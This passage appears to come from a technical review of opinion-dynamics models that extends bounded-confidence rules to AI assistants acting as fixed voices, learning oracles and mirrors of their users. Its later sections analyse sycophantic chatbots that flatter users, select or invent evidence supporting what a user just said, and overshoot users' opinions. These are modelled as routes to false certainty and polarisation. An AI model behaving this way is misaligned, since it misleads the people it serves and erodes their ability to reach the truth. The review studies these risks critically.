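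Molignini tried to prove that the number of switches is always finite. The proof has a gap, because an increasing sequence of values below 1 can be infinite. The conclusion is still correct, because the number of rounds a group needs has an upper limit that depends only on its size, which leaves only finitely many possible courses of events.

Hegselmann's correction concerns populations in which everyone has the same confidence bound, and it does not overturn Lorenz's result about mixed populations. It does complicate Lorenz's comparison of mixed populations with a single threshold for uniform ones, because a particular uniform group may reach consensus at one value of ε, fail at a higher value and succeed again at a still higher one. A threshold computed for large random populations is therefore a poor guide for a committee of ten. Averages over many large populations, like those of Schawe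 and Hernández, should be much less sensitive to rounding errors than a single run.

### Bounds that change with experience

People may also become more or less willing to listen to someone after talking to them. Li, Luo and Porter (2023), in *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds*, gave each pair of acquaintances a separate bound, c, which changes after every encounter:

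- if their opinions differ by less than c, they compromise, and c becomes c + g(1 − c)
- otherwise neither changes their opinion, and c becomes δc

Here g and δ are constants between 0 and 1. Suppose a pair's bound is 0.3, with g = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. The bound rises to 0.37 if they compromise and falls to 0.27 if they don't.

Li and colleagues proved that every pair's bound eventually approaches either 0 or 1. The bound approaches 0 if the two people end up in different opinion groups. So even when everyone starts with the same bound, the bounds end up very different. In simulations, some pairs ended with the same opinion and a bound of 0. These pairs had stopped listening to each other and came to agree through other people.

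On many kinds of network, the changing bounds led to fewer large opinion groups than fixed bounds did, though opinions took longer to settle. This suggests that consensus is possible from a lower starting bound. One likely reason is that two people who have compromised once can keep listening to each other even if others later move their opinions further apart.

Other kinds of experience can make consensus harder to reach. When Weisbuch and colleagues let bounds shrink as people grew more certain, a population that would otherwise have agreed split in two. Kan, Feng and Porter (2022), in *An Adaptive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics on Networks*, kept the bound fixed but let people replace contacts whose opinions were too different, usually with more similar people. Consensus required a larger bound than in the standard model. The bound needed for consensus can therefore rise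 or fall, depending on whether people avoid disagreement or learn to tolerate it.

Unequal bounds, combined with random outside influences such as the media, could also produce larger differences of opinion in the long run, according to a study that Li and colleagues mention.

### Estimating confidence bounds from online discussions

In *Change my Mind*, Pansanella, Morini and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate individual confidence bounds from the largest political forum on Reddit. They collected the contributions of about 1.09 million users between May 2018 and December 2019. They used a language classifier to score each post from 0 (anti-Trump) to 1 (pro-Trump), and took each user's average score for a month as that user's opinion.

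The method assumes that users average their opinions with those of the people they talk to, one at a time, starting with the most similar. Suppose a user at 0.5 exchanged comments with people at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Averaging with the first person gives 0.55, averaging that with the second gives 0.625, and averaging that with the third gives about 0.76. If the user's score the following month is 0.62, the closest result is 0.625, so the estimated bound is the distance between the user's original opinion and the second person's, 0.2.

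Most estimates were below 0.2, but some were close to 1. The distribution hardly changed over the 20 months, and individual users' estimates were also fairly stable. Neutral users had the narrowest bounds, while Democrats' bounds spanned the widest range.

These numbers may be unreliable for several reasons. The method assumes that somebody influenced the user. If the user in the example had moved to 0.45, away from all three contacts, the estimated bound would still have been 0.1. The monthly scores are also noisy. Users had only a 60% to 70% chance of staying in the same political category from one month to the next, and it is unlikely that so many people really changed their politics that often. Part of the difference between neutral users and others arises because someone in the middle of the scale cannot be very far from anybody. Pansanella and colleagues also could not estimate a bound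 for 40% to 50% of users each month.

Even if the estimates are right, they don't support a simple prediction. Pansanella and colleagues note that a bound below 0.2 is enough to divide a uniform population. But Lorenz found that consensus was still possible in the kind of mixture where many people have narrow bounds and a few have very wide ones.

*Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (Luan, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that examines only whom people talk to. It uses data from the same Reddit forum over 24 months, Italian Twitter replies about COVID-19 vaccination, and Twitter follower networks on six contentious American topics. For each user, it measures the distance between the lowest and highest opinions among the people the user replied to or followed.

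The median range was 0.33 in the first month of Reddit data, 0.19 in the vaccination data, and between 0.29 and 0.56 in the follower networks. Each range covers both sides of the user's opinion, so a range of 0.33 centred on that opinion corresponds to a confidence bound of roughly 0.17. The ranges were narrower than if users had chosen contacts at random.

The researchers also compared users' real contacts with random contacts spread over a range of the same width. On Reddit, 55% to 60% of users were closer to their real contacts than to the random ones, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The effect was generally stronger in the follower networks, which is not surprising, since people often reply to argue.

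The results show that people tend to choose similar contacts, but not that there is a cut-off. Anyone's contacts include a lowest and a highest opinion, so this measure produces a finite range for everybody. The results also don't show that those contacts change anyone's mind. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier analysis of the Reddit data gave "only limited support" to the model's rule for how opinions change. Recommendation algorithms may also have narrowed the ranges by limiting what users saw.

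### Does influence really stop at a distance?

Laboratory experiments can test this more directly, because researchers decide which opinions people see. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2014), in *Is there negative social influence?*, asked participants to rate their opinion from 0 to 100, showed them one other participant's opinion, and asked again. In a second experiment, they gave some participants a reason to dislike the other person.

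Participants moved further when the other opinion was further away, and the relationship was roughly linear, as plain averaging predicts. Under bounded confidence, movement should fall to zero beyond some distance. The experiments also gave no evidence that people move away from those they disagree with or dislike, which counts against models that rely on repulsion, such as Meadows and Cliff's.

If people have different cut-offs, their average movement might show no sharp drop, but it would not follow a straight line either. Suppose the cut-offs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At distance d, a share 1 − d of people still listen, and each of them moves by μd. The average movement is therefore μd(1 − d), which rises until d = 0.5 and then falls. A straight line would require the same share of people to listen at every distance. Some participants could be ignoring everyone, but few could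 have a cut-off within the range that the experiments covered.

According to *Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users* (2020), most empirical studies support the straight-line relationship, while some find that influence is greatest at middle distances and a few find that people move apart. One study that supports a peak at middle distances is *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013), in which 59 people answered 15 questions, saw another participant's answer and confidence level, and could then revise their own. Such a peak is compatible with a mixture of sharp bounds and with the relative agreement model, where influence fades gradually.

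People who don't change their minds may be stubborn in general or may reject only opinions far from their own. Researchers can tell which only by showing the same person opinions at several distances.

The laboratory may also remove the main way confidence bounds operate, because participants had to look at the other person's opinion, whereas people online can ignore it or never see it. Bounded confidence may therefore be a better description of whose opinions people choose to hear than of how they react to them. If so, an assistant could get past the bound by showing a user an opinion far from their own that they would never have looked for.

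### Whose bound an assistant would change

A mixed population has no single critical value of ε. The outcome depends on how widely the bounds vary, where the open-minded and closed-minded people are on the opinion scale, and sometimes who happens to meet whom first.

Knowing whether assistants make people more or less open-minded on average is therefore not enough to predict how opinions will change. If everyone in Lorenz's first simulation has a bound of 0.22, the population splits in two. An assistant that narrowed the bound to 0.11 for half of them could produce a consensus, possibly one far from the centre. In Schawe and Hernández's simulations, an assistant that made only the most open-minded people more open could break up a consensus. The effect would depend on who used the assistant most, since frequent users may have started out more or less open-minded than occasional ones.

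An assistant could also change how far users listen to it without changing how far they listen to their neighbours. Li and colleagues do not model assistants, but under their rule, every exchange with an assistant that always agrees with its user would count as a successful compromise. Starting from a bound of 0.3 with g = 0.1, the user's bound towards the assistant would reach about 0.76 after ten exchanges. If the assistant then expressed an opinion 0.7 away from the user's, the user would take it seriously but ignore a neighbour with the same opinion.

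To test any of this, researchers would need to show people opinions at several distances from their own, some from other people and some from an assistant, and record how far each person's opinion shifts. They would need to repeat the test after weeks of normal use, and record how much each person used the assistant and where their opinions started. The Reddit data cannot provide these measurements because they were collected between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

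## One assistant that gives everyone the same opinion

Modellers studied fixed voices well before chatbots became common, and a fixed voice is one of the roles an AI assistant can have in these models. Hegselmann and Krause added one to their own rule in *Opinion Dynamics under the Influence of Radical Groups, Charismatic Leaders, and Other Constant Signals* (Networks and Heterogeneous Media, 2015).

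The signal has a fixed opinion R and a strength m. Anyone whose opinion lies within ε of R includes the signal in their average, as if m extra people held that opinion:

x_i(t+1) = [Σ_j x_j(t) + mR] / (n_i + m)

The sum and n_i are the same as in the ordinary Hegselmann–Krause rule, which still applies to anyone whose opinion is more than ε from R. The strength m can stand for the number of people in a radical group, the weight that followers give to one charismatic leader, or the intensity of a campaign. It could also stand for how much users trust an assistant.

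### Why a stronger signal can win fewer people

If Anna's opinion is 0.4, Ben's is 0.6 and Carla's is 0.8, with ε = 0.24 and the assistant's signal at 1, only Carla is close enough for the signal to influence her directly.

| Round | Anna, Ben and Carla with a signal of strength 1 | Anna, Ben and Carla with a signal of strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.88 |
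| 2 | 0.55, 0.63, 0.80 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.77 | 0.55, 0.55, 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.55, 0.55, 1.00 |
| End | 1, 1, 1 | 0.55, 0.55, 1 |

The weak signal pulls Carla up as much as Ben pulls her down, so she stays at 0.8 while Anna and Ben move closer to her. All three then drift to 1 together. The strong signal moves Carla to 0.88 in one round. That puts her 0.28 from Ben, too far for him to keep listening to her, so nobody connects him and Anna to the signal anymore.

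The same thing happens in larger groups. *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (Hegselmann, 2014), a short forerunner of the joint study, simulated 50 ordinary people and a group of radicals fixed at 0.9. With ε = 0.2 and five radicals, the chain of influence from the radicals to the rest broke in the fourth round. Hegselmann then varied ε from 0.01 to 0.5 and the number of radicals from 1 to 50. For some values of ε, adding radicals steadily reduced the number of people who ended at 0.9. For others, nobody ended there with a few radicals, all 50 did with somewhat more, and fewer did with more still. A very weak signal probably fails because the crowd draws the people near the signal towards the middle and out of the signal's range.

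In another version, people average their confidence bounds as well as their opinions, and the radicals have a bound of 0. Contact with radicals therefore makes people less open-minded, and the radicals can win everyone over only if the starting bound is much larger. Hegselmann warns that these results come from one run per setting, always with 50 people at evenly spaced starting opinions. Random starting opinions would form uneven clumps, which could change the results.

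Once a group agrees, the strength of the signal affects only how fast the group moves. If n people share the opinion x and R is within ε of it, they move to (nx + mR)/(n + m), which is closer to R, so they eventually converge on R. If R is further away, they ignore it at any strength. Under this rule, a moderate assistant can move a group further than an extreme one. With ε = 0.25, a town that agreed on 0.6 would move all the way to 0.8 if the assistant were there, but an assistant at 1 would have no effect.

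### A language model as the fixed voice

Li, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics*, made an early attempt to put a language model into the Hegselmann–Krause rule. (This is a different team from the one that studied adaptive confidence bounds.) Opinions run from −1 to 1, and there are three kinds of people:

- Non-users average the opinions of contacts within ε, giving more weight to well-connected contacts. They also keep a random share of their old opinion, which represents stubbornness.
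- Partial users do the same, but include the assistant in the average when its opinion is within ε of their own.
- Full users adopt the assistant's opinion in the first round and keep it.

The assistant has as much authority as a person who is connected to everyone, and its opinion stays constant throughout a run. If a partial user has 20 contacts whose opinions are within ε of their own, and each contact is connected to half the population, the assistant would get 1/11, or about 9%, of the weight the user gives to others.

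Li and colleagues tried 11 values of ε, 11 opinions for the assistant and 66 ways of dividing the population into non-users, partial users and full users. They ran each of the 7,986 combinations 100 times. The population's average opinion moved towards the assistant's, and the size of that shift did not correlate significantly with either ε or the mix of users. More full users brought faster agreement, while more partial users brought slower agreement and a wider spread of opinions. The standard deviation of opinions averaged 0.267 when nobody used the assistant, 0.370 when everyone used it partially and 0 when everyone relied on it fully. The paper bases its claim that partial reliance gives 38.6% more diversity on the first two figures.

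"Diversity" is too favourable a term for this increase, which may partly be polarisation, because the standard deviation measures disagreement of any kind. An assistant with an extreme opinion can stop people with similar opinions from moving towards the centre with everyone else, which widens the spread by creating a separate group.

The paper also reports that a ratio of about 4:12:1 between non-users, partial users and full users is best for diversity. This matches the mix that produced the most separate opinion groups, which was 23% non-users, 71% partial users and 6% full users. But ε was 0 in those runs, so partial users ignored the assistant unless they already agreed with it, and behaved like non-users. The ratio of non-users to partial users is therefore no evidence of how many people should use an assistant.

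Full users reach consensus because the model defines them as copying the assistant, so their agreement is not a discovery. A real person who consults an assistant about everything still has friends and may still disagree with it. The useful comparison is between non-users and partial users, and its result depends on the assumption that partial users ignore the assistant when its opinion is too far from their own.

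Li and colleagues keep the assistant's opinion fixed because individual users have a negligible effect on a model's output. This assumption is reasonable for one conversation, but millions of users together can influence a later version if its developer trains it on what they write or prefer.

### An assistant that learns from everyone

Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, studied the simplest assistant that learns. Its opinion, O, is the average of everyone's opinions in the previous round, and each person gives it a weight β:

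x_i(t+1) = βO(t) + (1 − β) × (average opinion of everyone within ε of i)

In simulations of 500 people, everyone converged on about 0.5 if they always listened to the assistant. This happened at every weight tested, even 0.01, and at small values of ε that would otherwise leave many separate groups.

For example, suppose two equal groups start at 0.3 and 0.7 and the assistant stays at 0.5. With β = 0.01, each group moves 1% of its remaining distance to the assistant in every round. If the confidence bound ε is 0.16, the groups come within range of each other after 92 rounds and merge.

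When people listened to the assistant only if its opinion was within ε of theirs, several groups usually remained. Groups far from the average were not influenced by the assistant, which could have brought them together. A few runs still ended in consensus, mostly when ε was large and the assistant's weight was small, so that it drew people toward its opinion slowly enough for others to follow.

Rodrigo also set the true answer to a factual question at 0.8 and let some people observe it. When they gave the truth a lot of weight, they moved to it too fast and left the rest behind, just as Carla left Ben. An assistant that everyone always heard could fix this. If it had enough weight, the whole population reached the truth even when only 5% of people could observe it.

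When everyone could observe the truth, however, the assistant could slow their progress towards it. In one run, people gave the truth a weight of 0.01 and the assistant 0.32. They first gathered around the assistant's opinion before moving slowly towards 0.8. By the model's arithmetic, they would then close about 0.5% of the remaining gap per round, compared with 1% without the assistant.

### The lock-in hypothesis

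Rodrigo's assistant passes on opinions without making anyone more certain of them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for certainty, and shows how a population could become sure of something false because a model learns from users who have already learned from the model.

The formal model has one assistant and N − 1 users, all estimating an unknown number. In every round, each of them makes a new, imperfect measurement. The users combine their measurements with the assistant's latest estimate, and the assistant combines its own measurement with the users' estimates and broadcasts the result. Users do not talk to each other. The assistant's trust in each user is λ₁, and each user's trust in the assistant is λ₂. A trust of 0.1 means treating the other's estimate as if it had a tenth of its stated precision, where precision is 1 divided by the variance.

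The mistake is that everyone treats the others as independent sources. A user's measurement goes to the assistant and comes back looking like confirmation. The user then reports greater certainty, and the assistant learns from that report as well. Each round trip multiplies the recycled precision by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this product is below 1, the echoes fade and new measurements eventually correct any early error. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a constant rate, so early measurements outweigh all later ones. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone reaches the truth with probability 1 when the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 when it is greater. With 100 users, the product is exactly 1 if trust is 0.1 in each direction, and 4 if trust is 0.2 in each direction.

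This is less alarming than it sounds, because the theorem does not establish how far the shared belief is from the truth. The final estimate is still a weighted average of measurements. If errors are independent and unbiased, the average of 100 measurements typically has a tenth of the error of a single one, so a population could be permanently overconfident in an answer that is nearly right. But if everyone's early errors lean the same way, averaging cannot remove them.

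The threshold also depends on how trust changes with the number of users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less. If an assistant treated all its users together as one source, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1). Lock-in would then require λ₂ above 1, meaning that users would have to trust the assistant more than themselves, however many users there were.

Qiu and colleagues next simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each had a written belief on a topic from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, such as whether population decline would be good for young people. Another copy of the model played an authority that read all the beliefs and broadcast a summary. On all four topics, the simulated people converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale between two opposing positions. In one case, their average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

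The formal model does not explain that movement. An assistant that pools everyone's views equally should produce a consensus near 0.5, as Rodrigo's did. The way the language model summarises or revises beliefs must have moved the consensus towards an extreme. Qiu and colleagues also saw some beliefs become more hedged, at a rate that varied with the language model. The extreme consensus may therefore be due more to GPT-4.1-Nano than to feedback itself.

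### Signs of feedback in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the effect among real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They arranged the concepts from users' messages in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches, and measured how widely the concepts were spread across it. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

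The diversity of these concepts fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards on three occasions when the site switched to a new version of a model. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them. All six of its measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

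Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. An update can change what people use a model for, even if the new version has learned nothing from their earlier messages. The study also measures the diversity of concepts, whereas the hypothesis is about opinions. Two people who argue opposite sides of abortion raise many of the same concepts, so concepts can become less diverse while opinions stay as far apart as before. A better test would be to ask the same users for their opinions before and after an update that only some of them receive.

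Training could also narrow opinions without false confidence. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe a model by Peterson in which an AI leaves out information far from the average, and human knowledge shrinks to a narrow part of the truth.

### What if the assistant learns too slowly?

A newer model suggests that feedback can also delay changes of opinion. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, gave each simulated user a personal assistant instead of one that everyone shares. At each step the assistant's picture of the user's values moves a fraction r of the way towards the user's current values. The assistant pulls the user towards this slightly outdated picture with strength a, while experience pulls the user towards the values that best suit current conditions with strength w. If those conditions change by v at every step, the user ends up behind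 them by

v(a + r)/(rw)

With the paper's default settings of a = 0.1, r = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the user lags by 40 steps' worth of change. Without an assistant the lag would be 20 steps, and with an assistant that learned ten times more slowly it would be 220.

The same equations describe the average user of a shared assistant that learns the average of all users' values, as long as conditions are the same for everyone. A shared assistant that developers rarely retrain could therefore keep a whole population's values out of date.

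Tomašev and colleagues call this risk value lock-in, but in these equations the user does eventually catch up after a single change in conditions, only later. The model also assumes that one set of values suits current conditions best and that experience leads people towards it. That is easier to accept for a practical norm, such as how to work remotely, than for a dispute about nuclear power.

### When one voice unites people and when it divides them

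For a single shared assistant, the outcome depends mainly on whether people still listen to it when they disagree with it.

| The assistant's opinion | If everyone always listens | If people listen only within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Everyone ends at the assistant's opinion | Some may join it while others stay apart |
| The average of its users' opinions | Everyone agrees, near the starting average if influence is balanced | Several groups usually remain |

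The top-left result is the same as under DeGroot averaging, where Carla brought everyone to her opinion once she stopped listening. Even if people give the assistant a weight of only 0.01, they close at least 90% of their distance from it within about 230 rounds, whatever ε is. Unless the assistant's opinion is extreme, everyone ends up with nearly the same moderate opinion, which is the main alternative to the prediction that assistants will polarise people.

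The guarantee no longer holds if some people never consult the assistant. Users move towards its opinion, but non-users follow only if they stay in contact with users. A trusted assistant that changes its users' opinions quickly may therefore divide them from everyone else, while one with less influence might gradually move everyone towards its opinion.

Competing assistants can also divide people who start out in agreement. Suppose everyone in the town starts at 0.5, then half begin to use an assistant fixed at 0.2 and the other half use one fixed at 0.8. Each resident always gives weight β to their own assistant and the remaining weight to the average opinion of residents within ε. As long as the two halves stay within ε of each other, they settle at 0.5 − 0.3β and 0.5 + 0.3β, or 0.47 and 0.53 when β = 0.1. If ε is 0.2, the halves end up more than ε apart once β exceeds one third, and each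 then moves all the way to its assistant's opinion.

Some evidence suggests that people listen to an assistant they disagree with. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI weakened firmly held conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But those participants had agreed to have a conversation, whereas an ordinary user can close the window or ask someone else.

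*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) gives a first hint that language models could make a group's opinions more uniform. A network of people and language models seemed to converge faster than a network of people alone, which kept the most diverse opinions. But the researchers ran each of these two networks only once.

Results from groups made up entirely of language models suggest the opposite. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of the agents stubborn did little to persuade the others, moving the final average opinion by at most 0.15. In groups that used one small model, it often prevented agreement, cutting the share of runs that ended in consensus from 90.7% to 16.7%.

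## An assistant that mirrors each user

A mirroring assistant takes its position from each user instead of holding a fixed one. If it repeats the user's opinion exactly, it moves nobody in a bounded-confidence model, because the two opinions are already the same.

Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, an assistant that exactly echoes its user's opinion slows the change in that opinion. If Ben averages his own opinion with those of three neighbours, and the assistant counts as four more people who agree with him, his opinion moves only half as far in each round, as a more stubborn person's would.

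An assistant that mirrors its users can therefore push them towards an extreme only if it expresses a stronger version of their opinion, makes them more certain of it, or takes up time they would have spent with other people, as in the partisan confidence model.

An assistant can also mirror its user's past opinions, as the personal assistant does in the model by Tomašev and colleagues. They compare its effect to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people always stay partly attached to their initial opinion, except that the assistant's anchor moves as the user's opinion changes. On its own, such an assistant doesn't make anyone more extreme than they have already been.

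### An assistant that overshoots

Suppose the assistant voices the opinion kx to a user at x, on the scale from −1 to 1, where k is the amplification factor. It overshoots the user if k is above 1 and moderates them if k is below 1. One exchange changes the user's opinion to

x(t+1) = x(t) + μ[kx(t) − x(t)] = [1 + μ(k − 1)]x(t)

The numbers here are illustrative, not measured. With k = 1.2 and μ = 0.3, the user's opinion grows by 6% per exchange. A user at 0.2 hears 0.24 and moves to 0.212, a change they would hardly notice. After 24 exchanges they are at 0.81. Once they pass about 0.83, the assistant can only voice 1, the end of the scale, and after 28 exchanges they are past 0.95. A user who starts at −0.2 moves just as fast in the other direction. With k = 0.8, opinions shrink by 6% per exchange and halve in about 11 exchanges.

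Averaging still cannot take anyone beyond the most extreme opinion they hear, but the assistant supplies a slightly more extreme opinion each time, so that limit no longer protects users.

Conversations with friends who are near neutral can cancel this growth. If they shrink the user's opinion by about 5.7% after each exchange, the two effects balance, because 1.06 × 0.943 is about 1. If they shrink it by more than that, the opinion fades. The value of k above which the user becomes more extreme therefore depends on how strongly friends pull the opinion back. If they shrink it by 10% each time, k must exceed about 1.37.

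But in a town that leans one way, friends do not pull people towards neutral. Suppose 60% of residents start at 0.4 and 40% at −0.2, with a confidence bound of 0.7. Everyone consults the assistant, with k = 1.2 and μ = 0.3, and then moves partway towards the average opinion of residents within their bound.

| Movement towards that average per round | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10% | The camps draw together, the minority crosses neutral in round 8, and everyone ends at 1 |
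| 3% | The camps drift apart, stop listening to each other in round 5, and end at 1 and −1 |

Conversation brings residents' opinions closer together but does not change their mean, while the assistant increases the mean by 6% per round. Talking to neighbours can therefore prevent polarisation but produce an extreme consensus instead. To prevent both, residents need to hear from people whose opinions do not drift with the town's.

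An assistant that mirrors its users may also have a lean of its own. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared GPT 5.4 mini's responses to neutral requests with its responses to requests that revealed the user's stance. In tasks other than writing assistance, the responses tended to move towards the user's stance, but unevenly. On each of six topics, the model also tended to lean to one side, whatever the user thought.

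In the model, such an assistant voices b + kx to a user with opinion x, where b is the assistant's lean. With k = 1.2 and b = 0.04, the dividing line between users who drift to 1 and those who drift to −1 moves from 0 to −0.2. Mild opponents at −0.1 would slowly become supporters. A town with nobody below −0.2 would reach an extreme consensus even if its residents never talked to each other.

If k is below 1, the same assistant has exactly the same effect as a fixed voice at b/(1 − k). With k = 0.8 and b = 0.04, the assistant mostly mirrors each user, but all users still move gradually to the same opinion, 0.2, closing 6% of the remaining distance per exchange.

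### Why the confidence bound gives little protection

A fixed assistant at 1 has no effect on a user at 0.2 whose confidence bound is 0.5, because they are 0.8 apart. An assistant that overshoots the user's opinion by a fifth starts only 0.04 away and is never more than 0.17 away, even when the user has become very extreme.

Only users with a confidence bound below 0.17 ever stop listening, and some of them have moved a long way by then, because the bound shuts out distant opinions but not a long series of nearby ones. With a bound of 0.1, a user who starts at 0.2 moves to about 0.51 over 16 exchanges before the assistant's answers fall out of range.

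Users are better protected when they stay partly attached to their first opinions. Suppose a user moves 10% of the way back to their starting opinion after each exchange. With k = 1.2 and μ = 0.3, someone who starts at 0.2 then settles at about 0.43 instead of drifting to 1. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports a similar effect among language models simulating people. The models distorted the beliefs they had to express, and in groups that only averaged opinions, the distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus. The same distortions had little effect when the simulated people stayed partly attached to their first opinions.

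### Becoming more certain without moving

An assistant that repeats a user's opinion exactly leaves that opinion in place but can still change how certain the user is. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that language models expressed agreement in more certain language, and disagreement with more hedging and empathy.

An example from the relative agreement model shows why this difference matters. Suppose a user is at 0.4 with an uncertainty of 0.8, and μ = 0.3. If the assistant confidently agrees, with an uncertainty of 0.2, the user's uncertainty falls to 0.62. If it argues for 0 in hedged terms, with an uncertainty of 1, the user's uncertainty rises only to 0.82 and their opinion moves only to 0.35.

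After the assistant confidently agrees five times, the user's uncertainty is about 0.3. A neighbour with opinion 0 and uncertainty 0.3 would have had full influence on the user before those exchanges, but now has none. Without changing the user's opinion, the assistant has made it harder for anyone else to change.

In Batista and Griffiths's calculation, the average belief across many users stays constant only because of how the assistant chooses its examples. Suppose a user thinks a hypothesis is 70% likely, and states it as their view 70% of the time and the alternative the other 30%. The assistant takes whatever the user states as true and returns a typical example of it. The user therefore sees examples in exactly the proportions they expected, so their belief stays at 70% on average.

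If the assistant instead picks the example that best supports what the user has just said, the average belief rises. When each example is 1.5 times as likely under the hypothesis it supports, one exchange raises the average from 70% to about 73%. So choosing the most supportive example is a form of overshooting, even if the assistant never states an opinion.

### How a rational user becomes sure of a falsehood

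In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Kartik Chandra and colleagues model a chatbot that chooses its evidence in this way. The user wants to know whether a claim such as "vaccines are safe" is true. Each round has four steps.

1. The user says that the claim is true or that it is false. The more strongly they believe one answer, the more likely they are to give it.
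2. The chatbot obtains two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with a probability of 60%.
3. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, the chatbot gives whichever reply best supports what the user has just said, and invents evidence if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always chooses at random.

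Each reply multiplies the odds in favor of one side or the other by 1.5. A user who starts out undecided becomes more than 99% sure of one side once that side has had 12 more replies than the other.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each sycophancy rate π and counted the users who at some point became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Almost none did when π was 0, but the share was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached half at π = 1. When π is 1, the evidence has no effect, and the user settles on one of the two answers, depending largely on what they say first. A chatbot that invented evidence at random also misled some users, but fewer than a sycophantic one.

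These settings also imply a tipping point, which the paper does not calculate. Once a user is sure enough of the falsehood, they state it so often that most replies support it. The table gives the confidence at which this happens.

| Sycophancy rate π | If the chatbot can invent evidence | If it can only select true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | never |
| 0.5 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 80% |
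| 1 | 50% | 71% |

At π = 0.5, a single misleading reply moves an undecided user to 60%. If the chatbot can invent evidence, the user is already at the tipping point. If it can use only true evidence, the user reaches the tipping point only when misleading replies outnumber accurate ones by six.

This explains why, in the simulations, restricting the chatbot to facts lowered the share of misled users but did not stop it from rising with π. A chatbot can mislead someone without lying by choosing which facts to mention.

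At π = 0.1, neither kind of chatbot has a tipping point, so evidence would eventually bring everyone back to the truth. The simulations still counted more misled users than at π = 0, because they counted anyone who reached 99%, even briefly, as misled.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how sycophantic it was. Far fewer of these users became sure of the falsehood. When the chatbot could invent evidence, their risk was clearly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but it fell from 0.6 upwards because the flattery became obvious. A chatbot restricted to facts was more dangerous to these users than one that could invent evidence, because a biased selection of facts is harder to detect.

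The paper treats its ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist being misled. That is doubtful, at least for the simulated user who knows nothing about sycophancy, because this user gives every reply full weight as evidence. A person who gives chatbots little weight would be much harder to mislead. The simulated user also has no friends, doctors or newspapers to consult. And the model assumes a fact that is either true or false, so it fits a question about vaccine safety better than a dispute about whether a town should want a power station.

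### How much flattery is needed?

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe a similar process as movement across a landscape with one or two valleys. The user's position is H, the logarithm of the odds they give to a false view. At 0 they are undecided, and positive values favour the falsehood. Without random disturbances or outside evidence,

dH/dt = aH − r₂eᴴ + r₁e⁻ᴴ − r₂ + r₁

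Here r₁ is the user's own tendency to move from the true view to the false one, and r₂ is their tendency to return. The gain a is the strength of the assistant's echo multiplied by the user's susceptibility to flattery. If either factor is zero, the assistant has no effect.

When r₁ and r₂ both equal r, the tipping point is a = 2r. Below it, being undecided is the only stable state, and the user returns to it. Above it, there are two stable opinions, and a slight lean at the start determines which one the user ends up with, so a population of such users would polarise.

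Users just past the tipping point become only moderately certain. With r = 0.5, the tipping point is a = 1. At a = 1.2 a user settles at about 74% confidence, and at a = 2 at about 90%. Reaching 99% would take a gain of nearly 11. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, confidence keeps growing because users count every reply as new evidence and never forget any. In this model, the pull back towards doubt strengthens as the user becomes more certain. Neither team fitted its model to real users' beliefs, so the difference between 74% and 99% depends on an untested assumption about whether conviction fades.

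Users who lean towards the truth are harder to trap. With r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6, a user without an assistant would give the falsehood a 40% chance. Two valleys can exist only if a² > 4r₁r₂, which here means a gain above 0.98, but this condition is not sufficient. Solving the equation shows that the false valley appears only when the gain reaches about 1.68. Below that, flattery makes this user more confident of the truth.

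Outside evidence can push a user out of the false valley. With r = 0.5, the push must exceed about 0.33 if the gain is 1.5, and about 0.90 if the gain is 2. The user then stays on the true side even if the evidence stops, because the assistant now mirrors the correct view. But if the assistant selects only the true facts that suit its user, this adds directly to the gain.

The same researchers added social contacts to the model. In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), by Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, a few well-connected people learn the truth and ignore pressure to conform. They reduce the effective gain from a to

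a − Jdω

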